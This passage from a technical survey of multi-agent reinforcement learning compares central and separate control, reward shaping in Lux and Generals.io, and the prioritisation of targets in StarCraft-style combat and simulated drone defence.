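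$$\Delta_{\text{dec}} = \frac{C_{\text{dec}} - C^*}{C^*} \times 100\%$$

The researchers trained nine algorithms 10 times each and took the best run of each. The average price rose from 0.3% in the series system to 10.3% in the parallel one.

When every component is essential, each agent can look after its own and hardly needs to know what the others are doing. When there are spare components, whether a repair is worthwhile depends on who else is repairing. Suppose two components of a parallel system have both failed, a repair costs 10 and a system failure costs 100. If each agent assumes that its partner repairs half the time, it expects repairing to cost the team 15 and doing nothing to cost 55. Both agents therefore repair, at a total cost of 20, when one repair would have been enough. Bhustali and colleagues prove that methods that add up one value per agent make this mistake in the parallel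 case. In a series system, the same reasoning also favours repair by a margin of 40, but there both repairs are needed.

In the parallel system, the two controllers that chose from the full list of 81 joint actions came within 1% of the optimum. A third controller, DCMAC, also used every agent's information but sampled each agent's action separately, and it finished 6.8% above the optimum. The best method whose agents observed only their own component was 6.3% above. Pooling information therefore helped here only when the controller also chose the actions jointly. A factorised policy with access to all the information can in principle represent the optimum, so DCMAC's shortfall comes from training. The optimal policy maintains components 1 and 2 and lets the other two fail, whereas DCMAC's best run maintained only component 2.

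The 10.3% is an average over seven algorithms, including DCMAC, and rises to just under 11% without it. Some of this excess cost comes from ordinary training errors rather than separate control, as Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge. Central learners make such errors too. In the system that needs three of its four components, the best method with local information cost 1.7% more than the optimum, and the better of the two fully joint controllers cost 2.6% more. How the excess grows with team size is unknown, because four components were the most for which Bhustali and colleagues could compute a near-optimal solution.

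### When the central policy has the harder input

In *CHORUS*, Doshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept that a central policy should be an upper bound on performance, but in their experiments with real robots it did worse on average than CHORUS. The robots learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. People steered them through a task, and a network learned to copy the recorded movements. In CHORUS, each robot runs its own copy of a shared network on its own camera images, with a prompt stating which robot it is, and the robots exchange no messages. The central version started from the same pretrained model but took in both robots' observations and produced both robots' movements.

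In a task where one robot hands a book to another, CHORUS scored 0.833 and the central version 0.611 over 18 attempts each. That is 15 successes against 11, counting some half-successes, and chance could easily produce such a gap. Across three tasks, CHORUS did as well as or better than the central version.

Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the model's earlier training. The model had learned from single robots, with four image slots for the front, back, base and wrist cameras. The central version had to fill those slots with views from two robots, so the input no longer matched what the model had learned. The combined input was also larger, and it looked less like anything in the demonstrations whenever the robots drifted slightly out of step. A controller trained from scratch, as most of those in strategy games are, avoids the first problem but can still have the other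 two.

The choice of demonstrations also favoured separate control. Doshi and colleagues picked ways of doing each task in which every robot could see its teammate and the objects it needed, so a central policy had little extra information to use. They acknowledge that some tasks do need central control, such as opening two grippers at exactly the same control step. But central control also has practical drawbacks. The policy must wait for the slowest connection each time it chooses actions, and its robots must share a control rate, although one robot here ran at 30 steps per second and the other at 15.

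### Speed and failed parts in a crawling robot

*Learning to crawl* describes a simulation in which central control was more robust than separate control, although it might seem more fragile because everything depends on everything else. The crawler is a row of suckers joined by springs, loosely inspired by an octopus arm. A wave of contraction runs along it automatically, and the learners, which again use tables of values, decide only which suckers grip the ground at each moment. A separately controlled sucker senses only whether its neighbouring springs are stretched or compressed, while a central controller senses all the springs and sets all the suckers.

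With 12 suckers, the crawler moved about 17% faster under central control than when each sucker had learned its own policy, and about 30% faster than when the suckers shared one policy. The wave of compression travelled the whole length of the body under central control but died out near the middle under the shared policy. These speeds are averages over the best 250 of 500 policies saved as training continued, not over 250 independent runs. The central controller also both senses more and chooses actions jointly, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

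In the failure test, one randomly chosen sucker acted at random at each step. The centrally controlled crawler lost less than 10% of its speed, and those with separately controlled suckers lost about 20%. When the same sucker failed all the time, speed fell most if that sucker was at the head. Fully distributed crawlers then lost about 60% of their speed, but crawlers with two control centres, each running half the body, lost less than 20%. This is probably because a sucker under central control responds to the state of many springs, so the others can partly make up for a faulty neighbour. The test covered only broken suckers, so the results don't apply to a broken controller or a cut line to it.

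The central controller's table grows very fast. For 12 suckers it has $2^{11} \times 2^{12}$ entries, about 8.4 million, because each of the 11 springs has two states and each sucker has two actions. With two centres controlling six suckers each, each centre needs only $2^5 \times 2^6 = 2{,}048$ entries, and the crawler moved almost as fast. With 15 suckers, the single controller did slightly worse than three centres. With more than 15, training failed both for the single controller and when each sucker learned its own policy. The shared policy was slower, but it trained easily even for crawlers with more than 30 suckers.

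### Learning a decoy tactic together and playing it apart

Central control can also be useful only during training. The StarCraft experiments by Zhou and colleagues are an early example. Each unit has its own copy of a shared network, and during training it also receives messages from its teammates. Unit $i$ gives the message $v_j$ from unit $j$ a weight $c_{i,j}$, and the weights add up to 1. Its combined advice is

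$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{i,j}\, v_j$$

This model centralises information, because each unit's action depends on what its teammates observe, but the units still pick their actions at the same time. About three-quarters of the way through training, an extra penalty begins to push each unit's weight on its own message towards 1. Once the weights reach 1, messages from teammates have no effect, and the units can fight without them.

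In the hardest battle, a team of three Stalkers (a ranged unit) and five Zealots (a close-combat unit) faced the same army with one extra Zealot. By 3 million training steps, the central model had learned a decoy tactic. One Zealot drew off the enemy's main force of five Zealots, staying far enough ahead to take little damage, while the rest of the team split the remaining enemies and destroyed them group by group. When the enemy Zealots had killed the decoy and turned back, they were outnumbered, and the team divided into two groups to focus fire on them.

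At the same point in training, the units could not carry out the tactic without messages. The decoy died quickly, and the main force never organised an effective attack. The version without messages won almost no games, which shows that a team that has learned to depend on communication can fail when it suddenly loses it. After another 500,000 steps with the penalty, both versions played nearly the same strategy. Their final win rates, averaged over five training runs, were 94% with messages and 93% without. QMIX, which the method builds on, won 24% of games when trained without messages.

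Central control may still have had something to offer in battle, despite the near-tie. The penalty also acts on the central model, and Zhou and colleagues note that it makes this model adapt its strategy to what units can do without messages. A tactic that needed messages would probably have disappeared during training. Their account of the decoy tactic rests on illustrated example games, so it does not show how often the team used it.

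Distilling a joint policy into separate ones has since become a recognised approach, which Matsunaga and colleagues listed as a separate category in 2026. They note that central control during deployment is not applicable to many real systems, such as power grids and traffic signals. Their own method keeps the policies separate throughout training.

### A practical rule

Central control is worth using when the right action for one unit depends on what other units are doing or seeing at that moment, and when training can cover the joint actions that matter. If either condition fails, it is better to start by letting each unit choose its own action.

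Central control helps when several units must act at the same instant, provided that the connection is faster than the task. If a unit can watch its partner and respond a moment later, separate policies usually suffice. Central control also helps when any of several units could do a job but only one should, as it did in the parallel maintenance system.

Hidden information is a reason to use central control when one unit sees something that another needs and cannot infer. A better-placed camera or another way of doing the task may let each unit see enough for itself, so these options are worth checking first.

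As the number of agents grows, a single list of joint actions soon becomes impossible to explore. Such a list works for four components with three actions each, but tables failed beyond 15 suckers. A larger team can use a factorised or autoregressive policy, or several controllers that each run a small group. With any design, designers can count how often the policy's highest-ranked joint action is one it has rarely taken. If that happens most of the time, the team needs more training or fewer joint actions before a comparison is very informative.

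If communication may fail, the units must learn beforehand to act without it. Training with shared information and gradually withdrawing it is a reasonable compromise, as long as each unit can carry out what the team has learned using only its own observations.

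## Training until team tactics appear

An untrained team gets few chances to learn focus fire. Of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ ways in which five units can choose among five targets, only 5 have them all attacking the same one, which is the 1 in 625 mentioned earlier. But the odds improve quickly once the units begin to favour the same target. If each unit chooses that target with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly among the other four, all five agree with probability

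$$p^5 + 4\left(\frac{1-p}{4}\right)^5$$

This is 1 in 625 at $p = 0.2$, about 1 in 32 at $p = 0.5$ and about 1 in 3 at $p = 0.8$. The difficult part is the beginning, when something has to push the units towards a common target before the full tactic has ever earned a reward.

Rewards for intermediate steps, suitable opponents, easier starting positions or a very large number of games can help team tactics appear. Designers can also randomise whole plans instead of single actions. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), early training games follow randomly generated commands that last for a while, so the policy trains on sustained plans before a learned "strategist" starts choosing them.

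### How a result changes the policy

The systems described below all learn by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). After each batch of play, PPO compares how well things went after each action with what a critic had predicted. The difference is an estimate of the action's advantage, $\hat{A}$. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits how far one batch can move the policy. If $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

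$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, raising the probability of a good action from 0.20 to 0.22 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing more. A lucky game can therefore nudge the policy but not overturn it.

### Lux: one network for a thousand units

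*Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes in unusual detail how tactics appear under a true central controller. The study uses Lux, a game from a programming competition. Two teams start with one worker and one city tile each, on a square map 12 to 32 cells wide. Workers gather wood, coal and uranium and build city tiles, and city tiles build more workers or do research that unlocks the better fuels. A game lasts 360 turns, in nine cycles of 30 day turns and 10 night turns. Cities burn fuel at night, and a city that runs out disappears with all its tiles. The team with more city tiles at the end wins.

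On the largest map, a team can grow to about 1,000 units, and Chen and colleagues estimate the number of joint actions at roughly $10^{180}$. Their controller follows the GridNet design, which outputs action probabilities for every map cell, and its input includes the opponent's units. They trained the policy by self-play on one graphics processor and 600 processor cores.

The reward changed twice during training. In the first stage it was dense, with payments for building units and city tiles and for gaining fuel and research points. In the second stage the team received nothing until the game ended, and then

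$$\pm\sqrt{|N_{\text{self}} - N_{\text{op}}|}$$

where $N_{\text{self}}$ and $N_{\text{op}}$ are the two teams' city tiles and the sign is positive for the team with more. A lead of 100 tiles was thus worth ten times as much as a lead of one. In the third stage a win counted 1 and a loss −1, whatever the margin.

Chen and colleagues changed the discount factor along with the reward. The first stage used $\gamma = 0.99$, which reduces a result 360 turns away to $0.99^{360}$, or about 3%, of its full value. They therefore set $\gamma = 1$ for the later stages. Discounting can distort tactics as well as slow learning. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes how a discounted policy in another strategy game stalls when it is losing, to delay the −1, and takes needless risks when it is winning, to get the +1 sooner.

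To find out whether all three stages mattered, Chen and colleagues trained policies with some stages left out. They tested each policy on 12 by 12 maps against Toad Brigade, the program that won the Lux competition.

| Reward stages used | Win rate against Toad Brigade |
|---|---|
| Win or lose only | about 0% |
| Dense only | about 50% |
| Dense, then win or lose | about 70% |
| Dense, then size of lead | about 85% |
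| All three | just above 90% |

The team hardly learned to gather and build without dense rewards, but when trained on dense rewards alone, it stopped improving at the champion's level. The middle stage made the change easier because it taught the policy that having more cities wins.

Toad Brigade had used the same kind of network, so these win rates reflect the training more than the choice of central control. Chen and colleagues' policy also won 98% of 100 games against separately acting workers, but that opponent also differed in its network, used more than a dozen hand-set reward terms, and ran its city tiles by fixed rules.

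Chen and colleagues chose central control mainly to avoid working out which unit deserves credit for a result. It removes the need to write a separate reward for each worker, but it solves only part of the credit problem. The critic produces one value for the whole team, so if nine workers do something useful while a tenth wanders off, a good result makes all ten actions more likely. The wandering stops being reinforced only because it also occurs in games that go badly, and it takes many games for these effects to average out.

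### From single workers to plans for the whole map

Workers first learned the individual skills of moving to resources, gathering them and building, but they built more city tiles than they could fuel, and large cities collapsed at night. Chen and colleagues attributed this to poor coordination. The dense reward probably contributed, since it included a bonus for building a city tile but no penalty for losing one.

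After about 5 million games, dozens of units began to coordinate within a region. The policy placed city tiles near resources, in long rows that kept enemies out, and in compact blocks. Blocks save fuel because, under the game's rules, a city tile with $n$ friendly neighbours burns $23 - 5n$ units per night turn. Over a ten-turn night, an isolated tile needs 230 units and a tile with neighbours on all four sides needs 30. The policy was rewarded directly for building city tiles but not for arranging them in blocks, so the blocks are an emergent strategy.

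Chen and colleagues tracked this planning with the *city survival ratio*, the number of city tiles at the end of a game divided by the highest number during it. The ratio rose during training, which could mean that cities were lasting longer. It could also have risen because the policy learned to build late, since a team that builds most of its tiles late scores close to 1.

The last tactics to appear covered the whole map. Wood in Lux grows back by 2.5% a turn, but not in a cell that workers have completely cleared. The policy learned to leave trees standing, and in some games it collected more than five times the wood that the map had at the start. In one game that Chen and colleagues followed closely, it stored fuel until turn 240 and then used it for as many new city tiles as it could. Towards the end of a game it also cut down the trees it had preserved, and it sometimes finished with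 almost no fuel left. The benefit of such a plan comes over a hundred turns later, so it would have been hard to learn from a heavily discounted reward.

Training on small maps first saved much of the compute needed to reach this point. A policy trained on 12 by 12 maps won 90% of games against Toad Brigade on 32 by 32 maps after one to two million additional games. A policy trained from scratch on the large maps won only 20% after 1.6 million games.

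### The diagonal row

The most striking regional tactic is a line of workers standing corner to corner across the map. The line moves forwards and backwards as a whole, and when a worker dies, a new one nearby takes its place. Chen and colleagues say the formation guards territory and restricts the enemy's movement.

An unbroken diagonal of workers blocks enemy units in Lux because units move only up, down, left or right. Each move changes the difference between a unit's column and row by exactly one, so an enemy would have to step onto the diagonal to cross it, and it cannot enter an occupied cell. Five workers can seal off a corner this way and protect the ten cells behind them, while a right-angled wall of six would protect only nine.

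To check that the formation was learned, Chen and colleagues counted how often five or more workers stood in a diagonal row during a game of self-play. The count generally rose over training, and they conclude that the row is a learned strategy rather than an accident.

A rising count is weaker evidence of a learned tactic than it looks, because the number of chance formations rises steeply with the number of workers. If 14 workers stood on random cells of a 12 by 12 map at every turn, five in a diagonal row would occur about once in five games. With 28 workers, it would occur about nine times per game. A policy that learned only to keep more workers alive would therefore raise the count without learning any formation. The behaviour on screen, with workers advancing together and filling gaps, is better evidence.

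The count does not show whether the row helps win games. In self-play both teams use the same policy, so each wins about half the time however often the row appears. The policy got better against Toad Brigade as the count rose, but by then it was also planning its cities and saving its trees, which could explain the improvement. A direct test would prevent the network from completing the row, for instance by ruling out the move that fills the fifth place, and measure how much the win rate falls. The geometry is a good reason to expect the row to help, but the size of the benefit is unknown without such a test.

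### "Collective intelligence" under one network

Chen and colleagues claim that collective intelligence emerges in Lux, arguing that the group strategies arise from individual decisions without an explicit coordination mechanism. They are partly right, since nobody assigned roles, programmed formations or put a commander above the workers. The network also gives a separate set of probabilities for each cell, so each worker's action is sampled without reference to the actions sampled for the others.

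Still, "individual decisions" is a poor description, because one network computes every worker's action probabilities from the same map. The network has 16 main convolutional layers, each of which combines information from up to two cells away in every direction, so a worker's action can depend on anything within 32 cells, which covers the entire map. Chen and colleagues credit this depth with allowing agents to communicate. When a worker dies and another fills the gap, the network has received the gap as input and produced the move that fills it, so it serves as a learned coordination mechanism.

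The row is therefore emergent in how it arose, but it is not evidence that simple units can organise themselves as a flock does. A fairer test would use a version of the network in which each worker's action depends only on the cells around it. If the row still formed, local decisions would be enough to explain it.

### The next Lux: stuck at the first skill

Creus Castanyer used the same type of controller in the competition's second season, with less success. The new game has factories and robots on a 48 by 48 map. Each factory starts with 150 units of water and uses one per turn. To supply more, a robot has to find ice, dig it up and carry it back for refining. Until the policy learns all these steps, both players lose all their factories and the game ends around turn 150.

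The reward covered only digging and refining ice. After 220 million steps, about five days on eight graphics processors, the robots could gather ice and in many games survived all 1,000 turns. Results still varied greatly from game to game, which Creus Castanyer attributes to the changing maps and numbers of factories. He describes no team tactics like those in the first Lux. He proposed switching later to a sparse reward based on how much lichen the player had at the end, but did not try it. Another entrant, whose settings appear in *Lux AI Season 2 Training*, did switch rewards, moving gradually over 20 million steps from rewarding resource production to rewarding lichen growth and winning.

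Creus Castanyer's project probably stopped too early for tactics to appear. Its 220 million steps amount to 220,000 games at 1,000 turns each, or about 1.5 million at 150 turns each. In the first Lux, regional coordination took about 5 million games, though the two games differ too much for an exact comparison. The simulator ran at only 60 steps per second, so training for longer would have been slow.

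The policy trained against past versions of itself. Half the games were against the most recent copy and the rest were against older copies from a pool. This kept the opponents at a suitable level, which matters a great deal when the reward is only 1 or −1. The variance of the reward is $4w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the chance of winning. It is 1 for evenly matched teams and about 0.04 for a team that wins one game in a hundred. A beginner playing a champion loses nearly every game, so it learns almost nothing.

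### Attackers and guards

An opponent that is also learning can keep the games even and push a team to find new tactics, because old replies are inadequate against each new tactic. Deka and Sycara (2020), in *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, trained five guards to defend a fort against five attackers. Agents on both teams can fire a laser that kills opponents. The attackers win if any one of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill all the attackers or keep them out until time runs out. The agents on each team share a network and have no central controller, though every agent can see the position, heading and speed of all the others.

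The agents began by moving and shooting at random. Once the attackers had learned to approach the fort, the guards stood in front of it and fired continuously. The attackers then came from all directions so that one could slip in from the side. The guards spread out and shot them before they reached the fort. Next, most of the attackers advanced on the right while one waited on the left, then ran for the fort when the guards were busy with the others. The guards then spread out more widely. The whole sequence took one to two days on a laptop.

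The teams' rewards rose and fell in opposition as each side learned to counter the other's tactics. This is normal when both sides are learning, and it makes a team's reward during training a poor measure of its skill, because a falling reward may only mean that the other side has improved. Deka and Sycara later trained one policy for the guards against all the earlier attacker strategies, picking one at random for each game, and the guards' reward then rose steadily. Training against such a mixture stops a team from forgetting how to counter old tactics, but these attackers were fixed and could not learn new tactics in response.

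The designers shaped the contest more than the word "natural" suggests. They penalised attackers more than guards for a missed shot, because the attackers always won when the penalties were equal. Other rewards encouraged guards to stay at the fort and attackers to move towards it.

The reward list also makes the decoy tactic harder to interpret. Only the attacker that reaches the fort receives the large reward, and attackers shot by the guards lose points. The four on the right may therefore have been collecting their small rewards for getting closer, while the fifth learned that it was safer to wait. This would look the same as a planned decoy. Deka and Sycara present example games but do not report what happens to the lone attacker when the others hold back, which would help show whether the diversion was planned.

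### Generals.io: first place without shaping

The grid strategy game Generals.io is a good comparison because the same researchers trained agents for it with and without shaped rewards. Players collect army units on the cells they hold, see only their own territory and adjacent cells, and win by capturing the opponent's base, called the general. One policy controls the whole army but moves only one stack per turn. It therefore chooses among at most a few thousand options, and any coordination between stacks has to develop over successive turns.

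Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, started from 16,320 games by strong human players and had the policy imitate them before it learned by self-play. With only a win-or-lose reward, the policy soon settled on massing its army and attacking, which experienced defenders could beat. They then added a potential-based reward. It gives each state a score $\Phi$, here based on how the player's land, army and castles compare with the opponent's, and adds the change in score to the reward:

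$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a score of zero at the end of the game, the additions over a whole game sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. A player who captures land and loses it again gains nothing overall from the additions, so the best policies stay the same. The dense reward in Lux doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards city tiles even if they all collapse.

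The agent trained with reward shaping won 71.9% of games against the agent trained without it. After further training against a pool of three past versions of itself, it ranked among the top 25 players. It also learned to create small islands of territory behind enemy lines and attack from them, although the reward had no term for this tactic.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) dropped the human games, the reward shaping and the pool of opponents. The new agent learned only from winning and losing against its current self. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. By the time Straka wrote his account, it had fallen to second place.

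A fast simulator and an easier start made up for the missing help. The new simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor, and the final training run used hundreds of times as much play as the 2025 agent's. On a full-size map, a policy that moves at random almost never finds the enemy's general, so Straka and colleagues first placed the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart. They widened the distance in stages, each time the policy could win 60% of its games against a player making random moves, until it reached 17 to 28 steps.

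Shaping still helped when training was short. In a comparison with four runs per reward, the shaped policies won 75% of head-to-head games after one day of training and 65% after two, by which time two of the four matched pairs were even. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not run the comparison for longer. Straka also describes an earlier comparison in which shaping made the policy worse, though the newer experiment is better controlled.

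### When shaping is needed

A win-or-lose reward is enough when an untrained policy's own actions win some games and the simulator can run enough games for the policy to learn from those wins. The Generals.io agent met the first condition only because the generals started close together. In Lux, the policy trained on wins alone started with the full game, and its win rate stayed at about 0%. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest trying an easier version of the game before adding rewards for intermediate steps. For example, training on the second Lux could begin with full-length games in which robots start next to a factory, already carrying ice, and later games could start them further away.

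It is unclear how far the Generals.io result applies to large teams, because the Generals.io policy didn't have to find a good combination of hundreds of simultaneous actions, as the Lux controller did. A faster simulator might have made the dense stage unnecessary for Lux too, but with $10^{180}$ joint actions, random play could easily miss the useful ones.

Shaping also influences which tactics appear. Huang and Ontañón warn in *Action Guidance* that a policy can learn to maximise the added rewards instead of the real objective. Even potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, affected how agents played Generals.io. Depending on the weights for land, army and castles, training produced players that expanded more aggressively, hoarded their armies or went for castles. The tactics can differ because the guarantee covers only the best policies, and training in practice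 stops before reaching them.

If shaping rewards are necessary, it makes sense to remove them once the agents have learned the basic skills, as the Lux study did, and to keep training on wins alone. Tactics that fade during this last stage were probably there for the extra reward, while those that survive have at least stayed in use without being rewarded directly.

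## Working out which opponents are key and whether the policy disables them

An enemy is key if removing or disabling it would improve the team's expected result more, for the effort spent, than doing the same to any other enemy. Let $V$ be the result the team can expect from the current state, $V_{-i}$ the result it could expect if enemy $i$ vanished, and $c_i$ the effort of removing that enemy, for example in seconds of fire. The key opponent is the enemy with the highest

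$$K_i = \frac{V_{-i} - V}{c_i}$$

Anyone with a copy of the game can estimate how much an enemy matters by playing on many times from the same state, with and without that enemy, and comparing the results. The estimate depends on which result is measured, because the enemy that most endangers a win may not be the one that reduces reward the most. It also depends on how the team plays afterwards, since removing a healer helps little if the team then shoots at random. In a simple enough fight, basic arithmetic gives the best order of attack.

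### Firepower divided by health

Suppose a team deals damage at a constant rate $D$ and can reach every enemy. Enemy $i$ has health $h_i$ and deals $a_i$ damage per second until it dies at time $T_i$, so the team suffers

$$\sum_i a_i T_i$$

Killing everyone takes the same total time in any order, so the team can only choose who dies early. Take two enemies that die one after the other, first $i$ and then $j$. If the team swaps them, $i$ lives $h_j/D$ seconds longer, which adds $a_i h_j/D$ damage, and $j$ dies $h_i/D$ seconds sooner, which saves $a_j h_i/D$. Nobody else's time of death changes. Killing $i$ first is therefore at least as good whenever

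$$\frac{a_i}{h_i} \ge \frac{a_j}{h_j}$$

The team takes the least damage if it kills enemies in descending order of damage rate divided by health. In any other order, it kills some enemy immediately before one with a higher ratio, and swapping those two reduces the damage.

Furtak and Buro (2010), in *On the Complexity of Two-Player Attrition Games Played on Graphs*, proved this for one unit fighting many. They also proved that the unit should keep attacking each target until it dies, because splitting its fire delays the first death without bringing any later one forward. A team can use the same rule while its combined damage rate stays constant, but that rate falls once the team starts losing units.

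For example, suppose a team that deals 20 damage per second faces a guard and an artillery piece. The guard has 200 health, so it takes 10 seconds to kill, and it deals 10 damage per second. The artillery has 60 health, so it takes 3 seconds to kill, and it deals 15 damage per second. If the team kills the guard first, it suffers $10 \times 10 + 15 \times 13 = 295$ damage. If it kills the artillery first, it suffers $15 \times 3 + 10 \times 13 = 175$. The ratio of damage per second to health is 0.05 for the guard and 0.25 for the artillery, so the rule correctly puts the artillery first.

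### Adding a healer

The opponents might also include a healer with 80 health that deals no damage but restores 8 health per second to whichever ally the team is attacking. Under the simple rule, the team would attack the healer last because its ratio is zero. But while the healer is alive, the team's 20 damage per second is reduced to a net 12 against any other opponent.

| Order of attack | Artillery dies after | Guard dies after | Damage suffered |
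|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery, healer, guard | 5 s | 19 s | 265 |
| Healer, artillery, guard | 7 s | 17 s | 275 |
| Artillery, guard, healer | 5 s | 21.7 s | about 292 |

The other three orders, in which the guard dies before the artillery, result in at least 395 damage. The healer should die second. Killing it before the guard takes 4 seconds but shortens the attack on the guard from 16.7 seconds to 10. If the healer died first, the guard would die 2 seconds sooner, preventing 20 damage, but the artillery would fire for 2 seconds longer, adding 30.

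Small changes in the units can change this answer. If the healer restored 9 health per second instead of 8, attacking it first would be best, by about one point of damage. A good policy may therefore shoot the artillery first in one battle and the healer first in a very similar one.

The definition of a key opponent agrees with the table. Removing the artillery lowers the least possible damage from 265 to 140, a reduction of 125 for 5 seconds of fire, or 25 per second. The reduction is 22.5 per second for the healer and 11.4 for the guard. The definition and the table must agree because the enemies together deal 25 damage per second. Killing enemy $i$ first therefore means taking $25\,c_i$ damage plus the least damage possible without it. For the best first target, that sum is the overall minimum, which makes $K_i$ exactly 25. For any worse target, the sum is larger and $K_i$ is lower.

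Some support units make their allies more dangerous instead of harder to kill. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units*, modelled an army facing two enemy forces, each with a supply unit that does not fight but increases the damage its force does. They gave each target a "threatening rate", meaning how quickly firing on it reduces incoming damage. In one battle, the two fighting forces had rates of 0.32 and 0.35, and their supply units had rates of 0.288 and 0.6. The best plan was to attack the second supply unit first. Its loss cut the second force's rate to 0.15, so the army attacked the first force next. Ignoring both supply units still won the battle, but starting with the first supply unit lost it. In another battle with different numbers, the best plan never attacked a supply unit.

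### Stuns and wasted shots

A stun briefly stops an enemy from acting, and the best enemy to stun is not always the best one to kill. In the fight above, a two-second stun at the start prevents 20 damage if it hits the guard, 30 if it hits the artillery, and about 33 if it hits the healer. Stunning the healer prevents the most because the artillery then dies after 3.7 seconds instead of 5, and the healer and guard also die 1.3 seconds sooner. If stunning takes no time away from shooting, the team should shoot the artillery and stun the healer.

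The value of a stun also depends on its timing. A stun just before a kill may achieve little, because it prevents no damage after the target dies. Such a stun can be decisive if it stops the target from escaping, but targets cannot escape in these fights.

The arithmetic so far also leaves out overkill, the players' term for firing more shots at an enemy than it takes to kill it. In the StarCraft battles in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2016), a flying unit called a Wraith has 120 health and loses 20 per hit. Six hits kill it, so if 15 Wraiths all fire at the same one, nine shots are wasted. Two groups of six would kill two enemies and leave three Wraiths free to start on another. For fights in rounds, Furtak and Buro replace the health in their ratio with the number of rounds the kill takes, rounded up. A unit that deals 20 damage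 per round then needs two rounds to kill an enemy with 21 health, the same as for one with 40.

Avoiding overkill can matter more than ranking the targets. In *Fast Heuristic Search for RTS Game Combat Scenarios*, Churchill, Saffidine and Buro (2012) tested hand-written rules in simulated StarCraft fights with two to eight units a side. A search program that looked a few moves ahead scored 90% against units that followed the ratio rule and 91% against units that attacked whichever enemy had the least health, so the ratio made little difference. When units followed the ratio rule but skipped enemies that their teammates' shots would already kill, the program's score fell to 87%. The score of a weaker version fell from 42% to 32%. The simulator left out healing and stuns, so the experiments could not show whether a rule that accounted for a healer's influence would do better.

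No simple ratio settles a fight between two whole armies. Furtak and Buro proved that even deciding whether one side has a guaranteed win is PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. Even a two-against-two fight can require bluffing. In one of their examples, choosing the first targets at random raises a player's expected score from 0 (a draw) to 0.5 (halfway between a draw and a win). There may therefore be a good reason for a policy to vary which enemy it attacks first.

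### Focus fire in StarCraft

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2017) reported in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* that their network, BiCNet, learned "focus fire without overkill". BiCNet gives each unit a copy of the same network, links the copies in a fixed row, and passes information along it in both directions. Each unit receives a shared view of the battle and its own local view. Its action can depend on what every teammate observes, which makes BiCNet a central controller by the test used here. The policy is factorised because the units exchange internal signals rather than finished decisions, and each separately samples whether to attack.

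A BiCNet unit attacks by choosing a direction and a distance, which is harder than selecting an enemy, as units do in most StarCraft experiments. The reward is the health enemies lose minus the health the team loses, and each unit's share counts mainly the units it is interacting with. The reward has no term for several units attacking the same enemy, so focus fire would count as an emergent strategy.

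The evidence that BiCNet focuses fire without overkill is thin. Peng and colleagues show four frames and a video from a battle between 15 Marines and 16 enemy Marines, and call their analysis qualitative. They do not count wasted shots. The win rates give some indirect support. A rule that sends every unit after the weakest enemy won 90% of battles with five Marines a side but none of the battles of 15 against 16, where crowding and overkill become serious. BiCNet won 92% of the smaller battles and 71% of the larger ones, so it had probably learned something better than attacking the weakest enemy with every unit.

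It may have been something simple, however. A rule that sends each unit after its nearest enemy won 67% of the 15-against-16 battles, compared with BiCNet's 71%, and over 100 games that gap could easily be chance. Usunier and colleagues explain that the rule works because several units, but not all, usually share a nearest enemy, so they concentrate fire without much overkill. Because the rule does this without any unit taking account of its teammates, a test of coordination needs a nearest-target baseline.

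The battle was also a poor test of whether BiCNet could recognise a key opponent, since all 16 enemies were Marines. When every enemy deals the same damage, the ratio rule amounts to attacking the one with the least health.

Usunier and colleagues trained a more centralised, autoregressive controller. Each unit's input includes the targets that earlier units have chosen, which gives the policy the information it needs to avoid overkill. They compared three training methods on battles of 15 Wraiths against 17. One method taught the team to fire all 15 shots at one enemy, and it won 14% of 1,000 test battles. Their own method won 49%, compared with 20% for attacking the nearest enemy. Its policy had learned to spread its fire but not how many shots a kill takes, and it often sent more than six Wraiths after one target. They suggest that the extra shots may be insurance against losing an attacker.

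### Does a policy pick out one type of enemy?

Few published cases clearly show a central controller removing a particular type of enemy first, and the best candidates lack the counts needed to confirm it. One candidate comes from the same experiments, in a battle with three Zealots and two Dragoons on each side. Usunier and colleagues say that a good player would concentrate on the Dragoons, which take full damage from both unit types. Their controller won 90% of these battles, compared with 83% for the best hand-written rule, but they do not report which type it shot first.

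Another candidate is a simulated defence against drones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a central controller to choose a target for each of four defensive weapons from 50 incoming drones. The drones differ in explosive power, and the three protected zones are worth 2, 5 and 10. A drone that gets through does damage equal to its explosive power times the value of the zone it hits, so some drones matter far more than others.

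In 500 simulated attacks, the policy let through 41% of the possible damage, compared with 52% for a hand-written priority rule. Better priorities could explain the difference, but the policy's weapons were also locked on to a target 67% of the time, against 53% under the rule, perhaps because they swung back and forth less. The policy also received several past positions for each drone, so it could work out where the drone was heading, while the rule used only current positions.

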